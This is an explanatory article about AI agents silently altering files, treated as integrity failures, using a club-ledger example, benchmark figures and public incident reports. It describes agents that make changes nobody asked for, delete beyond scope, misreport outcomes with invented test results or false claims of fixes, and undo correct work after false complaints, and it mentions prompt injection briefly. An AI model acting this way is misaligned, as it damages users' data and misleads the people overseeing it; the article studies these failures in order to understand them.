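# Unintended Edits by AI Agents as Integrity Violations

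## What is an unintended edit by an AI agent, and what does integrity mean in security?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command shell, to carry out a task a person has given it. People now use agents to work on source code, reports and accounts. Sometimes an agent changes something outside the task or does the task slightly wrong. An unintended edit is a change to data that the person who gave the task did not ask for and would not approve, whatever its cause. Such an edit is called silent semantic corruption when it alters a file's meaning but the file stays well formed and nothing reports an error.

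The word "semantic" matters because text can change while its meaning stays the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well language models edit working documents, and it scored recipes by their meaning. Replacing 200 g of butter with 0.2 kg did not lower a model's score, while replacing it with 800 g lowered the score a great deal, even though both edits change only a few characters.

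An edit can also be unwanted without breaking anything. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a short function with a bug that a one-line change would fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Some programmers would have approved the other 59 lines and some wouldn't. This makes the definition awkward to apply, because it depends on what a person wanted, and the file doesn't record that.

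### How an agent changes a file

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does all the reading and writing on disk. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool on given inputs (for example, to read a particular file). The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

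Before a requested call runs, the harness can allow it, refuse it or ask the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six major harnesses do this. When an agent uses the built-in file tools to write inside the project folder, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask first, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor allow the write. Those rules do not cover shell commands, which an agent can use to run any program. Harnesses filter these commands by matching their wording, which does not reliably indicate what they will do to the files.

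An agent can edit through the file tools in two ways, one of which is a targeted replacement. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Text editor tool* describes a process in which the model supplies a file path, the old text and the new text, and the developer's application makes the swap. The old text must match exactly, including spaces, and the documentation tells developers to require exactly one match. If the application finds no match or more than one, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. A successful replacement leaves everything outside the matched text identical, byte for byte.

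The other way is to write out the whole file again. The model generates the full text, and the harness saves it over the old version. The model has to reproduce every line token by token, including the hundreds that the user never mentioned, and any of those lines can come out different.

Some agents still rewrite whole files because exact matching often fails. A single stray space is enough to prevent a match, according to *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026). In its tests with a standard replacement tool, 93.4% of GPT-5's edits went through without a formatting error, but only 75.6% of Kimi K2's did. The paper describes rewriting as more reliable when a file needs restructuring, but costly and error-prone when the file is long. Search-and-replace can also fail because the search text occurs in more than one place, which caused all 11 failures among the 97 edits in *Copy-as-Decode*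 (2026).

A failed match leaves the file unchanged, and the model gets an error message and can try again. The remedies are more worrying. Some developers loosen the match. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine matching methods in turn. One method finds the passage by its first and last lines and, if several candidates fit, accepts one whose middle has a similarity score as low as 0.3. A replacement can then delete text that the model never quoted. In another design, a large model drafts the change with placeholders, and a smaller model fills in the original code around it. *No One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), a survey of these strategies, mentions "unauthorized changes" as a known problem at the filling-in stage.

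Giving a model tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them to make narrow edits. Laban and colleagues ran some of their tests with a basic harness that let models read files, write files and run code. GPT 5.1 made 81% of its edits by writing files and 15% by running code. The newer GPT 5.4 made 49% by writing files and 45% by running code, so newer models may be relying less on writing files. The harness had no dedicated replacement tool, and a better harness might have shifted the figures further toward narrow edits.

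### Integrity and the rest of the security vocabulary

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a hospital, confidentiality fails if a stranger reads a patient's file. Integrity fails if a note about the patient's allergy disappears from the file, an example that Bruce Schneier's essay *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security) uses with murder as the motive. Availability fails if the surgeon cannot open the file during an operation.

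As a working definition, integrity is the property that data has not been improperly changed or destroyed. This is close to the wording in US law, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The *integrity* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists that phrase along with more than twenty other definitions, which differ on whether an honest mistake by someone with permission counts as improper.

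Accidents can cause a loss of integrity. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* describes how a corrupted database file led the US aviation regulator to halt all departing flights in 2023. Schneier thinks the security profession has paid too little attention to integrity. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he made this complaint at a large security conference in March.

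A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what to which data. Whoever or whatever acts on the data is called a subject. NIST's *subject* entry includes processes and devices as well as people, so a running agent is a subject. The data acted on, such as a file, is called an object. In a small club, the policy might let every member read the accounts file but only the treasurer write to it. An agent that the treasurer starts on a laptop normally runs with the treasurer's own permissions. The operating system will therefore let the agent change any line of the accounts file, because file permissions apply to the whole file.

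A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from data of any size. Changing a single digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's hash from Monday with its hash from Friday therefore quickly shows whether the file has changed.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer computes the signature with this key, which stays secret. Shirey (2007) explains in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that someone without the private key cannot forge the signature, while anyone can use the matching public key to verify where correctly signed data came from.

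### A club ledger and four faulty edits

A small example lets us compare different safeguards on the same mistakes. A club keeps a ledger of four transactions in a text file, using double entry. Each transaction has two legs, one for where the money went and one for where it came from, and the legs must add up to zero. Money coming into an account carries a plus sign, so income appears as a minus in its own category.

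| Transaction | First leg | Second leg |
|---|---|---|
| T1 dues | Cash +900 | Dues −900 |
| T2 venue | Venue +400 | Cash −400 |
| T3 printing | Printing +120 | Cash −120 |
| T4 travel refund to A. Rossi | Travel +210 | Cash −210 |

Closing cash is 900 − 400 − 120 − 210 = 170, and the club's bank account holds the same amount.

The treasurer asks an agent only to rename T3's category from Printing to Publicity. A careful targeted replacement would give "Printing +120" as the old text and "Publicity +120" as the new. The number 120 alone would not work as the old text because it appears in both legs of T3. One word in the file should change, and closing cash should still be 170. Suppose the agent instead returns one of four faulty versions.

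| Version | T3 category | T4 payee | T4 travel leg | T4 cash leg | Closing cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | Publicity | A. Rossi | +210 | −210 | 170 |
| Edit A | Publicity | A. Rossi | +120 | −210 | 170 |
| Edit B | Publicity | A. Rossi | +120 | −120 | 260 |
| Edit C | Publicity | A. Russo | +210 | −210 | 170 |
| Edit D | Publications | A. Rossi | +210 | −210 | 170 |

In Edit A, the agent renamed T3 correctly but also changed T4's travel leg from 210 to 120. It didn't change the cash leg, so T4 no longer balances, and its legs add up to −90 instead of 0.

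Edit B makes the same change to both legs of T4, so every transaction balances again. But the ledger now shows 260 in cash, and the club has only 170 in the bank.

Edit C changes the name on a refund from A. Rossi to A. Russo and leaves every number the same. If the club has a member called Russo, the ledger now records a payment to the wrong member.

Edit D leaves T4 unchanged. The agent changed the right word in the right place, but wrote "Publications" when the treasurer had said "Publicity". Anyone who later adds up the club's spending on publicity will get a total that is 120 too low.

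Edits A, B and C can happen only if a write reaches T4, for instance when the model rewrites the whole file and carries the 120 from one transaction into the next. Edit D can happen even when a replacement finds exactly one match and runs correctly, if the model supplies the wrong new text.

The example is invented, but people do ask for work of this kind. Laban and colleagues used the real accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, as one of their test documents. The tasks include splitting the ledger into files by expense category and merging them back in date order, and converting the amounts to euros. These tasks affect far more lines than a single rename does.

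### Why such edits are hard to notice

First, the software reports a successful save whenever the file is written to disk, whatever the file contains. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to verify an agent's changes, and its sample code for doing so checks whether a Python file still has valid syntax. All four faulty ledgers are well-formed text files and would pass an equivalent check on their format.

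The treasurer will probably read the agent's closing message, "I've renamed the category to Publicity", and move on. In Edits A, B and C, that message is true but incomplete. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In one, the agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. People tend to report harm they have found, and most of these users found it at once, so the collection probably contains few errors as small as a changed surname.

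The treasurer could miss an error even after reading the file, because people are not good at checking data by eye. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, randomly assigned participants to check typed data by reading it over, hearing it read aloud, or typing it a second time (the "double entry" of the title, which is unrelated to bookkeeping). Checking by eye left 14 times as many errors in the data. These were human typing errors, and an agent's errors may well be harder to spot, since a model's wrong answer is usually plausible, like the name A. Russo or a train fare of 120.

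Limited evidence from professional document reviewers points the same way. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tested three experienced reviewers on 47 genuine financial documents in which the identities had been swapped, without telling them about the changes. The reviewers raised no well-founded concern about most of the files. When they did catch an alteration, they did so by comparing details for consistency, not by spotting visible flaws in the editing. Three reviewers is a tiny sample, and these alterations were deliberate.

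Finally, checking takes time, and people use agents to save time. Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate work may lack the time or expertise to review the result. A treasurer can proofread four transactions, but fully reviewing four thousand could take longer than doing the renaming by hand.

Security researchers have studied improper changes to data since the 1970s. The field has formal models of integrity, including the classic ones by Kenneth Biba and by David Clark and David Wilson, and tools such as signed records, tamper-evident logs, consistency checks and backups. Can these models and tools describe, detect and repair edits like the four above? Much of that work assumes an intruder, or at least someone who exceeds their permissions, but the club's agent had permission to write to the ledger, and the treasurer had asked it to.

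## How often do agents change things silently, and what do they change?

Nobody knows how often agents make edits like the club's four in ordinary work. Finding out would mean comparing thousands of finished files with what each user wanted, and most users never make that comparison themselves. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, where researchers know what the finished file should look like, and from public complaints about agents that wrecked something.

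### Twenty edits in a row

The most detailed test is DELEGATE-52, the benchmark that Laban and colleagues built for their study of delegated editing. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography, and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), five to ten possible editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't need.

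To mark such a test, experts would have to write a correct answer by hand for every task in 52 fields, which would take a very long time. The benchmark instead uses pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting the Hack Club ledger by category and then merging it back. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so any difference in meaning from the original is damage.

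Call the original document s. After k edits, which make k/2 round trips, the model has produced a reconstructed document ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>. The reconstruction score is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

where sim is a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from 0 to 1, with a separate version for each field. The main experiment chained ten round trips, so k = 20. Every edit was a fresh session in which the model saw the current files and one instruction, with no memory of what it had done before. The models had no tools in this experiment and wrote out the changed files in full. These are some of the 19 models' scores, as percentages:

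| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields where most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 passing. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 fields.

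Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips, although the averages look like a gradual decline. Critical failures, defined as round trips that lose at least 10 points, account for between 80% and 98% of each model's total loss. In other rounds, the document came back almost perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 55%. In 14% of GPT 5.4's runs, the failure came in the first round trip.

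So ten good edits are fairly weak evidence that the eleventh will be good, though a careful reader has some chance of noticing a 10-point loss. The club's four edits would usually lower the score by much less than that in a ledger of realistic length, because one wrong amount among several hundred transactions barely changes it. Errors this small are part of the remaining fifth or less of the loss, and the benchmark is least informative about them.

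### Weaker models delete and stronger models alter

A file can lose points because entries are missing or because entries are wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting. Suppose a document with 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80. The five missing entries make up 0.05 of the loss, and the other 0.15 must come from entries that are present but wrong. (If the model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the method treats the whole loss as alteration.)

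Missing entries accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, which were among the weakest models in the test, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. A second analysis sorted individual failures by type and found a smaller gap in the same direction. Deletion made up 43% of failures for GPT 4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

The errors that the better models still made are hard to catch by eye, such as changing some of the amounts in a ledger while keeping every row. That ledger looks normal, whereas one missing a third of its rows looks short.

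### Longer files, more clutter and a simple set of tools

Longer documents and unneeded files made the damage worse, and both effects grew with the number of edits. In a separate experiment on GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after two edits, and documents of about 10,000 tokens scored 90.1. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so a short trial would have understated the effect of length. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

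Laban and colleagues also found that the model's final scores were around 20 points higher when it repeated a single pair of tasks ten times than when it cycled through different tasks. Each new kind of task seems to introduce different errors.

Tools made results worse for the four OpenAI models that Laban and colleagues tested with a basic harness, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4, even though tools let a model make narrow edits. This was partly because working through tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. A short program can rename a category, so this result isn't a reason for the treasurer to avoid a good find-and-replace tool.

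### What a round trip can and cannot show

The method measures how well content survives editing, but it doesn't show whether any single edit was right. In the club's rename, the forward instruction changes "Printing" to "Publicity", and the backward instruction reverses this. If the agent makes Edit C while following the forward instruction, the payee stays A. Russo after the backward one, which doesn't concern T4, and the score falls. If the agent instead makes Edit D and writes "Publications", a sensible model following the backward instruction will guess that this is the category in question and restore "Printing". The final ledger then matches the original and the score is perfect, although the treasurer would have had a wrong ledger in between.

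A model can also score well by carrying out only half of an instruction, because it then has less to undo. To measure how common this was, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual editing steps. The tested model had attempted the task in about 94% of them, but in 17% it had attempted only part of it. The scores are too generous to that extent.

Other features of the test make its scores too pessimistic as a guide to everyday use. Few people have an assistant restructure the same document 20 times without checking it. The restructuring is also demanding. GPT 5.2 did slightly worse on tasks that involved splitting and merging than on those that involved changing strings of text, though the correlations were tiny (−0.08 and +0.07).

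Microsoft, the researchers' employer, made some of these points after the paper attracted attention, in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall capability, task success or user experience. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and under 1% on average for Python. It also describes the harness as simplified and not representative of production systems, which can reduce such errors with verification steps and specialised tools.

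Most of this is fair, and the paper had already conceded much of it. The claim about production systems is the one that matters for the treasurer, but Microsoft, which sells such systems, gives no measurements to support it. Others have since tested such products.

### Tests on newer models

All 19 models tested in DELEGATE-52 are now out of date, and no one appears to have published benchmark results for the models of late 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But several other studies from the autumn of 2026 tested more recent models on related questions, and in all of them agents still made changes that nobody needed.

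The test of office files in *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) is the closest to the treasurer's situation. Each of its 170 tasks lists what must change and what must stay the same, so the test measures how often an agent does the requested job correctly but damages something else. On 50 easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex (labelled gpt-6-sol in the records) made the requested change correctly every time, but in eight of them it also made a hidden worksheet visible. On 70 harder tasks, it got the required changes fully right in 49, and in five of those it failed a check on something it should have left alone. WorkBuddy, another office agent, failed such a check in eight of the 45 tasks where it got the required changes fully right.

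That puts the rate of side effects at between 10% and 18% of the jobs that otherwise went well. This is the best available estimate of how often current products change things silently, but it is rough, because the researchers kept some outputs after retries and corrections, the checks sometimes require an exact text where another would do, and some changes, such as a worksheet becoming visible, may not bother anyone.

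Some individual cases are more troubling than the rates. According to the person who operated WorkBuddy, it replaced a formula for an average with the formula's current result. The cell is correct today but won't update when the underlying data changes. In another file, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but it also deleted the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice.

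Word documents can also look right when they aren't. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types bullet characters in front of each line instead of creating a list. The page looks much as it should, but Word doesn't treat the lines as a list, so later changes to it won't work properly. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the 642 cases, and Codex with GPT-5.6 passed 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks also made mistakes, averaging 82.8%. A failure can be an edit the agent missed or one it shouldn't have made, so these scores don't measure how often agents change things silently.

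*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures how much of a working software fix is unnecessary. It covers 6,728 successful bug fixes by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a standard set of Python tasks. The researchers undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers could probe, 89% changed how the program behaved, for instance by suppressing an error on some nearby input. So roughly one block in ten changed behaviour in a way the tests neither required nor detected.

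This does not contradict the loss of under 1% for Python, because the two studies measure different things. In DELEGATE-52, the model has to preserve code while making a precisely specified change and then undoing it. A bug fix is open-ended, so the model decides for itself how much to write. Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code to the steps where the agent wrote its fix and only 4% to leftovers from debugging, so cleaning up those leftovers at the end would not remove much of it.

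Code that is unneeded by this measure may still be wanted, because tests don't cover everything a programmer cares about. By the same measure, about 14% of the code in the human developers' own fixes was unneeded. On a stricter measure that also compared behaviour with the developers' fix, the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 percentage points. Whether agents over-edit more than people therefore depends on how need is measured.

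### What users report

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what goes wrong on real computers. The best source on those failures is Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 public reports, which covers February 2024 to March 2026. 205 came from GitHub issue pages, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and any case where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

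Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Among the 207 with harm or a working attack, overwriting was the most common kind of damage at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Agents overwrote source files with placeholders and replaced real content with generated data. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder. While installing software, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

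Where the agent's reaction is known, it usually carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% of these cases it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or a claim to have fixed bugs that were still there. Where the reports describe recovery, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

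In cases where the users' awareness is known, they noticed at once in 83% and found out later in another 10%. In 8%, the affected user never knew, and most of these were cases of stolen credentials that security researchers had reported. These figures don't show how often users notice bad edits overall, because a case is reported only if someone finds the harm, connects it with the agent and thinks it worth writing up.

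None of the four ledger edits is likely to lead to a complaint on GitHub. Bookkeeping software would reject Edit A, and the treasurer would probably correct the amount without telling anyone. Edit B is discovered when somebody compares the books with the bank statement, perhaps a month later, and by then the treasurer may well blame their own typing. Edit C might go unnoticed until A. Rossi asks why the books show no refund. Edit D could stay in the accounts permanently.

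Public reports therefore undercount silent changes by an unknown amount. They also can't be used to calculate how often such changes happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended well. They do document causes and show that the harm is sometimes permanent.

### When someone wrongly blames the agent

An agent can also damage a file because somebody tells it the file is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which the work starts out correct. The agent either inherits the finished work, with a record of why it is right, or does the work itself. It then encounters a false claim, in a message or a project file, that this work caused a problem.

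The accusation against the existing work doesn't say what to change. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the agent can't see the fact that would settle the matter, which may be on a provider's website, for example. A good agent should leave the work alone and ask for that fact. To measure harm, the researchers ran a fixed set of events against the final files and counted a run as damaging if any event failed. In one task, the agent manages the certificate a website uses for secure connections, and the events are 60 attempts to connect.

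Of the 14 models tested in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%, and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The harness also affected the rate. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

Overlooked evidence explains only part of the damage. In more than half of its damaging runs, Opus 5 had cited the evidence for the existing work before it made the change. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the old certificate after acknowledging that it had no replacement and that the removal would cut off secure connections.

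Mao and colleagues also tried a rule telling the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For two models across four harnesses, the share of damaging runs fell from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that never admitted a mistake would get a perfect score. A rule that makes agents more resistant to complaints therefore looks better in this test than it might in an office where some complaints are justified. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often false complaints occur in practice.

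A milder kind of false premise is a request to improve something that needs no improvement. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested this by asking agents to refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does) that was already clean. Before they first stopped, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each changed more than nine times as many lines as the program contained on a set of small programs. On larger student projects, the models changed between about half and nine-tenths as many lines as the project had. Some change was to be expected because the user asked for a refactoring, but hardly this much.

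The agent often announces these edits, and the user takes them for repairs. Suppose a committee member tells the club's agent that the refund to A. Rossi looks wrong and must have been 120, the same as the printing. If the agent changes both legs of T4 and reports that it has corrected the refund, it has made Edit B while reassuring the user.

### Sorting unintended edits by cause and by visibility

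Zhong and colleagues traced 76 of their 290 reports to an agent that pursued the wrong goal, 50 to one that went beyond the scope of its task, and 27 to one that used a tool incorrectly. Some reports fall into more than one of these groups. In the laboratory studies, agents also introduced changes by losing content when they rewrote something and by going along with a false premise. The ledger column in this table is illustrative.

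| Cause | Case from the evidence | What it could do to the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Agent deletes files that the user asked it to rename (Zhong and colleagues) | Edit D, a mild form: the agent renames the category to something else |
| Excess scope | Told to delete only the files it had created, agent deletes all the project's code (Zhong and colleagues) | Edit C, if the agent decides to "correct" the spelling of names as well |
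| Faulty tool use | Agent tries to delete a file named "~" and deletes the home directory, which that symbol stands for (Zhong and colleagues) | Edit A, if a loosely matched replacement lands in T4 |
| Lossy rewriting | Entries come back altered after a split and a merge (Laban and colleagues) | Edit A or B, if the 120 from T3 carries over into T4 |
| Yielding to a false premise | Agent removes a working certificate after a false complaint (Mao and colleagues) | Edit B, if someone insists that the refund was 120 |

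Edit B looks the same whether the model miscopied a number or relied on a mistaken committee member, but the two causes need different remedies. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent read and did.

How visible an error is depends on what a person needs to check to notice it. A wiped drive is obvious without checking anything. Edit A can be spotted from the ledger alone, because T4 no longer adds up. Edits B and C leave a ledger that still makes sense on its own, so the treasurer needs the previous version or an outside document, such as the bank statement or A. Rossi's claim form. Edit D changes only the word that was supposed to change, so the treasurer has to remember or look up the request to see the error.

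## Is a mistake by an authorised agent an integrity violation?

The treasurer's agent had permission to write to the ledger. If it changes A. Rossi's refund by mistake, whether that violates the ledger's integrity depends on the definition of integrity. The standard definitions differ on whether honest errors count as violations.

### Unauthorised, accidental or improper

Shirey's internet security glossary (RFC 4949) gives two definitions of data integrity. The first rules out any change, destruction or loss "in an unauthorized or accidental manner". The second, taken from the international standard ISO 7498-2, rules out only modification or destruction "in an unauthorized manner". An honest mistake by someone with permission therefore violates integrity under the first definition but seems not to under the second.

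The word "improper" in US federal law leaves the question open, but the NIST glossary also lists some clearer definitions. One, from a US Defense Department standard, requires that data match its source documents and not have undergone "accidental or malicious alteration". Another allows changes only "in a specified and authorized manner". Under that definition, the agent's edit to the club's data would be a violation, because the treasurer specified one change and the agent made a different one. By contrast, one entry treats integrity as a measure of "an attacker's ability to manipulate or remove data", which leaves nothing to measure when there is no attacker.

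The word "unauthorised" is also ambiguous, because an agent can be authorised to edit a file or to make a particular change. The operating system only controls access to files, and it allowed the agent to edit the whole ledger. The treasurer's request authorised a change to one word in T3.

Shirey distinguishes data integrity, which concerns whether values have stayed the same, from two related ideas. Correctness integrity concerns whether the information the values represent is accurate and consistent, though Shirey warns that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined. Source integrity concerns whether the values came from a trustworthy source. The table applies the main tests to the club's four edits.

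| Edit | Unauthorised, going by file permissions | Unauthorised, going by the request | Unauthorised or accidental | Inaccurate or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one leg of T4 changed | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
| B: both legs of T4 changed | No | Yes | Yes | Inaccurate |
| C: payee changed | No | Yes | Yes | Inaccurate |
| D: wrong new category | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

Edit D is hard to classify. The treasurer authorised a change to that word, but not to "Publications". Data integrity is about values staying constant, and the treasurer wanted this one to change. Even the new word's accuracy is debatable, because a printing bill could reasonably be filed under "Publications" in somebody else's books, and it is wrong here only because the club's treasurer chose another name.

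An edit can also violate data integrity while making the data correct. Suppose the refund had been 120 and the treasurer had mistyped it as 210. Edit B would then make the ledger accurate, but it would still change a transaction that wasn't part of the request.

Source integrity is of limited help in finding the error. In Edits A and B, the 120 in T4 came from the model and not from Rossi's claim form. But if the agent rewrote the whole file, every other number also passed through the model, including the correct ones. A test based on the source would then flag every line in the ledger and couldn't identify the wrong one.

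### The case for counting mistakes

Bruce Schneier argues most directly that a mistake can be an integrity violation. In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security), he includes "inadvertent mistakes" among integrity incidents and describes the undo button as an integrity measure. He compares integrity with privacy, where a website that leaves personal data exposed has had a breach even if nobody looked at the data. Likewise, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has had an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated it.

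The comparison proves too much, because it also implies that the club has a breach as soon as it lets an agent rewrite the ledger unchecked, even when the agent gets everything right. Most security people would call that a vulnerability and reserve "breach" for when something goes wrong.

Schneier was more careful in his talk at the RSA Conference in March 2026, where he discussed the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. According to SC Media, he pointed out that there was no malicious actor, called the event "definitely an integrity failure", and added that integrity failures causing widespread harm are also security failures. These are two separate judgments, so the club's ledger could have an integrity failure that is not a security failure, because the harm is small.

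His side can also keep the word "unauthorised". Having the password to the accounts doesn't authorise a bookkeeper to alter a refund, and the same goes for an agent. The objection that this stretches "unauthorised" to mean "unwanted" has force for open-ended requests, because people who delegate work rarely list every change they would accept. If the treasurer had asked the agent to tidy up the ledger, nobody could say exactly which edits the request covered. The objection has very little force when the request is for a rename.

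There is also a practical argument against requiring proof of intent. Edit B looks the same whatever caused it, and the cause could even be prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a receipt. If the treasurer had to establish intent before deciding whether the ledger had lost its integrity, they might never decide, whereas comparing the file with the old version and the request takes a few minutes. Opponents can fairly answer that the cause affects what to do next, since an attacker may have altered other files. But the treasurer can look into that after deciding that the ledger is damaged.

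### The case for leaving them out

Some security texts don't count honest errors as integrity violations. An undated Microsoft text for developers says that integrity, in the context of security, doesn't cover alteration through "nonmalicious, unintentional errors", which it leaves to error recovery. Under this division, security engineers deal with tampering and other engineers deal with faults. Clark and Wilson, by contrast, designed their model of accounting systems to prevent error as well as fraud.

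Dependability, the engineering discipline that studies system failures, has a vocabulary that suits the club's problem well. The standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a fault as the cause of a problem, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the moment when the service departs from what it should be. In Edit B, the fault is whatever led the model to write 120 in T4, and the errors are the two wrong amounts in the file. The errors are latent until somebody detects them. The failure occurs when the treasurer opens the ledger and tells the committee that the club has 260 in cash. A failure that occurs without warning is "unsignaled", the closest term in this vocabulary to silent semantic corruption.

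Avižienis and colleagues also sort faults by the state of mind behind them. Malicious faults are meant to cause harm. The rest are either mistakes, which people make unknowingly, or bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Engineers usually count both as accidental. This helps in applying Shirey's first definition to an agent that "corrects" the refund because a committee member insisted. The agent changed the refund deliberately, but the change still counts as accidental under this classification.

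They add another category, incompetence, for harmful errors by people who lack the skill for a job they have taken on. The category is for people and organisations, so it applies only loosely to a language model and might apply better to whoever gave the model the job. If a company has a model rewrite long files even though tests have shown that it loses content in them, calling the loss an accident understates the company's responsibility.

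Even if mistakes are treated as a matter of dependability rather than security, they can still be called integrity failures, because integrity is also an attribute of dependability. Avižienis and colleagues define it there as "absence of improper system alterations", and for security they narrow "improper" to "unauthorized". Their scheme therefore allows for an integrity failure that isn't a security failure, which is close to what Schneier said about small harms.

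Recent surveys of agent security tend to require an adversary for an integrity violation, though not consistently. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, defines goal integrity as pursuing the authorised objective "without adversarial redirection" and declines to treat general alignment failures as attacks. But it also defines action and authorization integrity, which requires an agent's actions to comply with the authority delegated to it. That definition does not mention an adversary, and Edits A, B and C arguably violate this kind of integrity.

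Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) also waver in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. They define integrity as protection from alteration by "unauthorized entities", which would exclude the treasurer's agent, but then list model mistakes and unintended actions among the risks that integrity should address. Their example of a model mistake still involves attackers, who register malicious software packages under names that models often invent. All six of their routes to harm start with an adversary, so none covers a plain copying error, even though their list of risks includes such mistakes.

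The more serious worry is that "violation" will lose its meaning. A longer essay on Schneier on Security lists the 1996 explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket as an integrity failure, because software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. It also lists an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men. If these count, integrity means that software works properly, and a security team responsible for integrity is responsible for every software fault.

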